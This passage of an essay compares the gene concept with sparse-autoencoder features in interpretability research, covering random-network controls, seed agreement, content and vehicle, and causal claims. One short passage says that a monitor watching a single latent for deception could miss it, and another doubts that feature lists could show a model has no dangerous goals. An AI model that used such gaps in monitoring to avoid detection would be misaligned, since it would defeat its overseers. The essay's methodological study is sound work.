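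These pass rates don't determine how many of the trained network's latents reflect something it learned. Suppose the others are artefacts that pass 60 per cent of the time, like latents in the random network. An overall pass rate of 70 per cent then fits very different cases:

| Pass rate of learned latents | Share of latents that are learned |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% |

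In the first row, for example, 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. Even if both networks had a pass rate of 60 per cent, every latent in the trained one could be genuine. A failed control shows that the score doesn't distinguish trained networks from random ones, so researchers can't use a high score as evidence that the network learned a unit, though the units may still be real. Similarly, yeast makes about as much RNA from random DNA as from a typical gene, but mutations and proteins provide separate evidence that yeast has genes.

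Heap and colleagues draw the same distinction. They state that they are not claiming SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned. They add that a random network still performs a simple computation, since it passes on which token it received, and that an SAE may describe this correctly. On this view, a latent for "the" in a random network is a real unit even though the network didn't learn it.

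Defenders of SAEs can also cite controls that the method passed. In models that play chess, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because individual words are already sparse and meaningful before any processing. Agreement between seeds also passed such a control, since most of GPT-2's stable latents disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised its weights.

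ENCODE's defenders similarly reply that its maps are lists of candidates. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* describes the project's aim as identifying "likely functional elements", and requires such an element to specify a product or have a mechanistic role in regulation. This is a good defence of the maps, because biologists can delete a candidate and see what changes, as they did with the limb enhancer of Sonic hedgehog. But it doesn't justify the 80 per cent figure, which counted the candidates before anyone had tested most of them.

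## Where the gene and feature cases agree and where they differ

Geneticists expected one unit to meet several criteria at once, and so did the researchers who hoped that SAE latents would be canonical units. Interpretability writers have more often likened features to cells than to genes, so the comparison with genes has to rest on the cases themselves:

| Criterion | Genes | Features found by SAEs |
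|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundaries | Coding stretches have exact ends, but biologists disagree about which stretches make up one gene | A latent's scope changes with dictionary size, and a "starts with S" latent can skip "short" |
| One unit per function | One antibody gene makes two forms of a protein, and one stretch of phiX174 DNA encodes two unrelated proteins | Two latents can do nearly the same job, and one latent can combine several concepts |
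| Complete inventory | About 20,000 human protein-coding genes, or more than 48,000 if every catalogued small reading frame counts | The largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained still reduced the error |
| Indivisibility | Recombination can split a gene, down to about one base pair | Many latents break down partly into meta-latents |
| Agreement between methods | Fly crosses and the microscope gave the same groups | Between 30 and 94 per cent of latents recur with a new seed, depending on the model and method |

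Genes and SAE features both fall short of what their first users hoped for, but in different ways. Biologists who disagree about whether D and E in phiX174 are one gene or two still agree about all 5,386 bases, where each protein starts and which amino acid each triplet adds. They disagree only about how to group these parts, whereas two SAEs trained with different seeds can produce different parts. Nobody has found a piece of an activation that plays the role of the base pair. Meta-latents do not qualify, because they also depend on a dictionary size that someone chose.

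Neurons are the visible parts of a network, but they don't confirm the latents. Anthropic's researchers took latents from an SAE with about a million of them and searched all the earlier layers for the neuron whose activity best matched each one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that the latents had almost nothing in common in meaning with those neurons. The latents were easier to interpret on average, which is a reason to prefer them. But most have no counterpart among the neurons, whereas Morgan's linkage groups had one that could be seen under the microscope.

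### Content and vehicle

The gene and feature cases are most alike in that each word has two meanings. Biologists identify a gene-P by a difference in a trait, whatever its sequence, and a gene-D by its sequence, whatever traits it affects. Similarly, "feature" can mean a property of the input, such as mentioning a dog, or a direction inside the network. Philosophers call the property the content of a representation and the direction that carries it the vehicle. A map's content is the territory it shows, and its vehicle is the lines on the paper.

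The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds single papers that use "feature" both for something in the network and for something in the input. In a 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues describe features as things that the early layers of a network contain, but also mention neurons that detect "dog related features", which belong to dogs. Newer definitions also differ. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subspace of the network's representation, whether or not it means anything to people.

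The parallel isn't exact, because geneticists identify a gene-P by its effect on the organism, whereas a feature's content usually concerns what the network responds to. A direction that researchers find by steering, such as the refusal direction, is closer to a gene-P, because they identify it by its effect on behaviour.

Treating the two meanings as one causes similar mistakes in both fields. In genetics, researchers found an obesity variant (a gene-P) inside FTO (a gene-D) and so focused on FTO as the cause. In interpretability, the corresponding mistake is to look at the texts that most strongly activate a direction, name what those texts have in common, and conclude that the network has a unit for it.

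*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated single entries of BERT's activation vectors. They confidently described one entry in three incompatible ways, each based on a different collection of text. They found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single entries, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The patterns were real properties of the sentences but not evidence that the direction was special. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a milder mismatch between a label and what a latent responds to, and warns that the latents in prominent demonstrations may not be typical.

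The opposite mistake is to assume that any content a model represents must appear in one particular vehicle, such as a single latent. Gemma 2 2B can identify S as the first letter of "short", but the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on that word, so a researcher who watched only that latent would conclude that the model can't. Someone who monitors a model for deception with a single latent could miss deception in the same way.

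Separating content from vehicle also clarifies an apparent error in SAEs, which sometimes merge two properties that tend to occur together. The resulting dictionary is wrong as a list of properties in the data, but Shi and colleagues point out that the network may have merged the properties too. If so, the dictionary describes the network correctly.

### Redefine the unit, keep several, or replace it

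Researchers in both fields have responded to these problems by redefining the unit, keeping several versions of it, or replacing it with something else.

Gerstein and colleagues redefined the gene as a union of sequences that encode related products. In interpretability, Nelson and colleagues tried to define an SAE whose result the data would determine, and Bhalla and colleagues proposed whole curved shapes as units. The definition that standard SAE training implies is worth changing because the training objective can reward splitting even when there is no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues drew data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every sparsity penalty up to a weight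 of about 7.

People who apply a new definition independently should arrive at the same units. Gerstein and colleagues' definition doesn't meet this standard where biologists disagree about what counts as a function. Nelson and colleagues' full method comes close to meeting it in simulations but not on real activations. If better training doesn't change that, the failure will be strong evidence against the approach. Shi and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs, which had seemed more promising, agreed across runs because the runs shared a starting point. When Brzozowski and Chung started each run independently, the archetypal method made the runs no more likely to agree.

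Griffiths and Stotz keep several gene concepts because biologists need them for different work. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar pluralism for networks and questions the assumption that there is "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the only correct one. Feature splitting may likewise be a choice of level rather than a failure to find the right units.

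Joshi and colleagues make this idea more precise by asking how much two descriptions of a network may differ before the difference matters for a task. Researchers who sort texts into two classes with a linear classifier can rotate, stretch or shift the representation without losing anything. Steering a model may require only the right subspace, whichever directions span it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. The reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found might therefore be good enough for steering but not for editing.

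One argument against pluralism is that the levels in biology fit together. In an example from Williams and colleagues, biologists can explain a nerve cell's firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. If dictionaries of different sizes were levels like these, researchers should be able to explain the latents of a small dictionary by those of a large one. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack, and Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split. Some dictionaries may therefore be rival descriptions instead of different levels of one mechanism. Pluralism would also be unnecessary if a single decomposition worked best for every task.

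The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt wanted to replace the concept of the gene. Griffiths and Stotz explain that his main evidence was position effects, in which moving a gene to another place on the chromosome changes its effect on a trait. Goldschmidt argued that mutations were small changes in the chromosome's structure and position effects were larger ones, so separate genes were unnecessary. Other geneticists did not adopt his view. Benzer's discovery that recombination can cut through a gene might have revived it, but biologists identified the gene with the cistron, partly because the chemistry of DNA offered a natural explanation of what a cistron was. In 2004 Kampa and colleagues suggested that counting transcripts would be more useful than counting genes.

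Bushnaq and colleagues replace latents with parts of the network's parameters. Smith raises the possibility that circuits (connected parts of a network that together do a job) come first, and that features are sometimes only a residue of what circuits do.

A replacement for the old unit has to serve the same purposes without having the same problems. Counting transcripts still has one of those problems, because yeast cells transcribe random DNA. Parameter decomposition handled changes in the number of parts better than transcoders did, but its parts still varied with the random seed. Smith's suggestion would look less likely if researchers could predict a model's behaviour on new kinds of input from a list of its features alone.

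### Checks from outside the method

Geneticists had more independent ways to identify genes than researchers have to identify features in language models. Griffiths and Stotz call these ways "epistemic pathways" to the gene. Cells in the salivary glands of fruit flies contain giant chromosomes with visible bands, and geneticists matched these bands to the maps they had made from crosses. They could then identify a gene in two separate ways, by its effect on a trait and by its place on a chromosome. Only with both could they discover position effects, in which a gene's effect changes when its place changes.

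Griffiths and Stotz also explain why crosses alone were not enough. Geneticists who used the theory of the gene to analyse traits could not easily question it. When a pattern of inheritance didn't fit, they looked for further genes, added a correction such as "penetrance" (the share of carriers who show a trait), or set the case aside. Studying the gene physically let them test assumptions that had been part of its definition. DNA sequencing later added a check that doesn't depend on any gene concept, because a machine reads the same bases whichever definition its operator uses.

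Researchers can read every activation and parameter in a network without a theory of features, and they know every calculation that the network performs on an activation. But nothing in those calculations marks where one feature ends and another begins, whereas coding sequences have start and stop signals.

Most of the evidence about features also comes from one family of methods. SAEs, transcoders and meta-SAEs all fit sparse sums, so they may share biases, which common tests don't always expose. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values, and that these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Some tests do distinguish learned directions from random ones, though. In a separate study of control over a specific task, SAEs with untrained decoder directions did markedly worse.

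There are now methods outside this family. Shi and colleagues describe one from Gurnee and colleagues, who measured how small changes to an activation affect the probability of each possible token, now or later in the text. This gave them one direction per token without training an SAE. They then separated out the part of a concept's vector that a few of these directions could account for, which was only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance. Swapping this part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

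The experiment shows that the parts of an activation that matter most for reconstruction can matter little for behaviour. Only a small fraction of SAE decoder directions aligned with the new directions, and most of the rest represented low-level information such as syntax. This partial agreement is more informative than agreement between two seeds of the same method, because the two methods have different objectives. However, Gurnee and colleagues used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

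### Several descriptions can fit the same activations

Without outside checks, it is hard to choose between descriptions that fit equally well. Suppose an activation contains a strength s for speech and m for music. A researcher could instead use the sum t = s + m and the difference d = s − m, because s = (t + d)/2 and m = (t − d)/2. Nothing is lost either way. In general, if an encoder r and a decoder q reconstruct an activation x, and a is any reversible transformation, then

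q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

Joshi and colleagues show that low reconstruction error can't determine what a latent means. Applying an invertible map a⁻¹ after the encoder r, and then a before the decoder q, changes the latents but leaves the reconstruction exactly the same.

Sparsity narrows the choice, but which description it favours depends on the data as well as the network. If most recordings contain only speech or only music, sparsity favours s and m, because they need one active latent for each of those recordings while t and d need two (allowing negative strengths). But if speech and music always occur at equal strength, sparsity favours the mixture, because d is zero and t alone is enough.

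One remedy is to use data in which concepts vary separately. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of examples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, the autoencoders recover the concepts that changed, but not their order or scale. They can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

Fly crosses had the same limit, which is why Morgan attributed all the effects of the white-eye mutation to one gene. But chromosomes reshuffle genes in every generation, so geneticists regularly got informative combinations. Interpretability researchers have to find or construct such combinations themselves, and even a large sample of ordinary text may not contain them.

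### What full access to a network adds

Networks are much easier to experiment on than animals. Lettice and colleagues had to breed mice to find out how the limb enhancer acts, whereas a researcher with access to a network's parameters can test whether a latent has any effect by running the same text twice and changing one number between the runs.

What such a test proves depends on the kind of claim. Joshi and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguish three kinds and use refusal as an example. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the activations are associated with refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that a particular change would have made the model refuse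 a request it had answered.

Even with exact reruns, which seem ideal for testing counterfactual claims, researchers have to specify what stays the same, because the rest of the network responds to whatever they change. Finding an effect also doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a component that retrieves facts about Paris may be one of several that jointly produce the answer.

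Joshi and colleagues also classified 186 claims from 50 papers and concluded that readers could interpret about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. That estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

The gap between association and use can be large. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can read parts of speech from BERT with more than 97 per cent accuracy. Yet when researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses an SAE to study this gap. If a probe multiplies an activation h by weights w, and the SAE writes h as a sum of decoder directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, then

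w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The probe is therefore most sensitive to the latents with the largest absolute values of w · dᵢ. Researchers can compare these with the latents that change the model's behaviour when removed. However, the comparison depends on which units the SAE learned.

A latent with the right direction may still be useless for control. In a simulation by Bal, described by Shi and colleagues, a well-trained dictionary had 22 latents that closely matched known features, but two of them stayed inactive whenever their feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, up to 17 did. A researcher who compared only directions would have counted these inactive latents as successes.

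In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Their example is a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region stops the birds from singing properly, but they recover after permanent damage to it. The temporary silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. In language models, the effect of disabling an attention head can instead understate the head's contribution, because later components partly compensate.

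Access also has practical limits, because only a company's own staff can rerun experiments on a model whose parameters it keeps private. A rerun also tests the same network again, whereas retraining produces a new one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many networks can perform equally well with different internal mechanisms, so even a perfect explanation of one may not apply to the next. Findings about genes carry over better because related organisms inherit genes from common ancestors. This is why studying mice could help explain extra digits in people.

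The method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids the problem by fixing a library of concepts before training and making every model produce its output through them. Engineers can then compare models concept by concept. But the models share these concepts by design, so their agreement can't show which units an ordinary network would have learned.

### Is the gene a fair precedent?

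The best argument for the precedent is that geneticists made progress with units they knew to be simplified. In 1918 R. A. Fisher showed that statistics on continuously varying traits were compatible with Mendel's rules. Geneticists could treat a trait such as height as if many genes each contributed equally to it. Griffiths and Stotz call this attitude "transparently instrumental", since geneticists could use the method without believing that the contributions were equal.

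Williams and colleagues would judge features the same way, by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, features have had some success. Shi and colleagues conclude that they support useful detection and intervention in particular settings. Smith, who is sceptical of the strong feature hypothesis, accepts that looking for features may be a good way to find examples of worrying behaviour. Finding one dangerous mechanism is useful even without a complete list of the others.

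The best argument against comparing genes with features is that the various gene concepts share a reference, the DNA sequence, and researchers in different fields can use nominal genes to point to the same sequence. A numbered latent in a public collection such as Gemma Scope provides a shared reference only for people who use that collection. After retraining, the number no longer identifies the same latent, and a label such as "deception" doesn't guarantee that two researchers are studying the same direction or the same kind of text.

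Some uses of features also demand more than geneticists needed from genes. Smith discusses the proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. The list would have to be complete, and everything important about the model would have to appear in it as a feature. Smith's counterexample is that when the chess program AlphaZero chooses a move because of a long search through possible continuations, there may be no internal variable that represents the reason. An incomplete gene catalogue can help a doctor find the cause of an inherited disease, but showing that a model has no dangerous goals would require a complete list of its features.

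Judging features only by their usefulness is also risky because success on a test task may not carry over to the real case. Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that interpretability researchers measure progress on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy carries over only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail in the real case. They cite probes built on SAE latents, which failed when the data changed. Geneticists faced this problem less often because they could follow up a statistical success by examining the DNA.

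Hu and colleagues take a precedent from neuroscience that is less encouraging than the gene. Some nerve cells respond selectively to faces, and researchers once used such cells to explain how the brain represents objects. They later turned to patterns across many cells, and then to how those patterns change over time. Interventions confirmed that face-selective cells contribute to recognising faces, but not that they explain how the brain does it. Researchers never doubted that those cells existed, whereas for many latents it is still unclear whether the network contains a corresponding unit.

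The gene is therefore a reasonable precedent for keeping several definitions of a feature and testing each against its intended use, but it gives little support for relying on the latents of any single dictionary. Biologists could use several gene concepts because they could check claims made under any of them against the same DNA. The nearest equivalent for features is a network's behavior when researchers intervene on it, which so far they have usually tested on a limited range of prompts.
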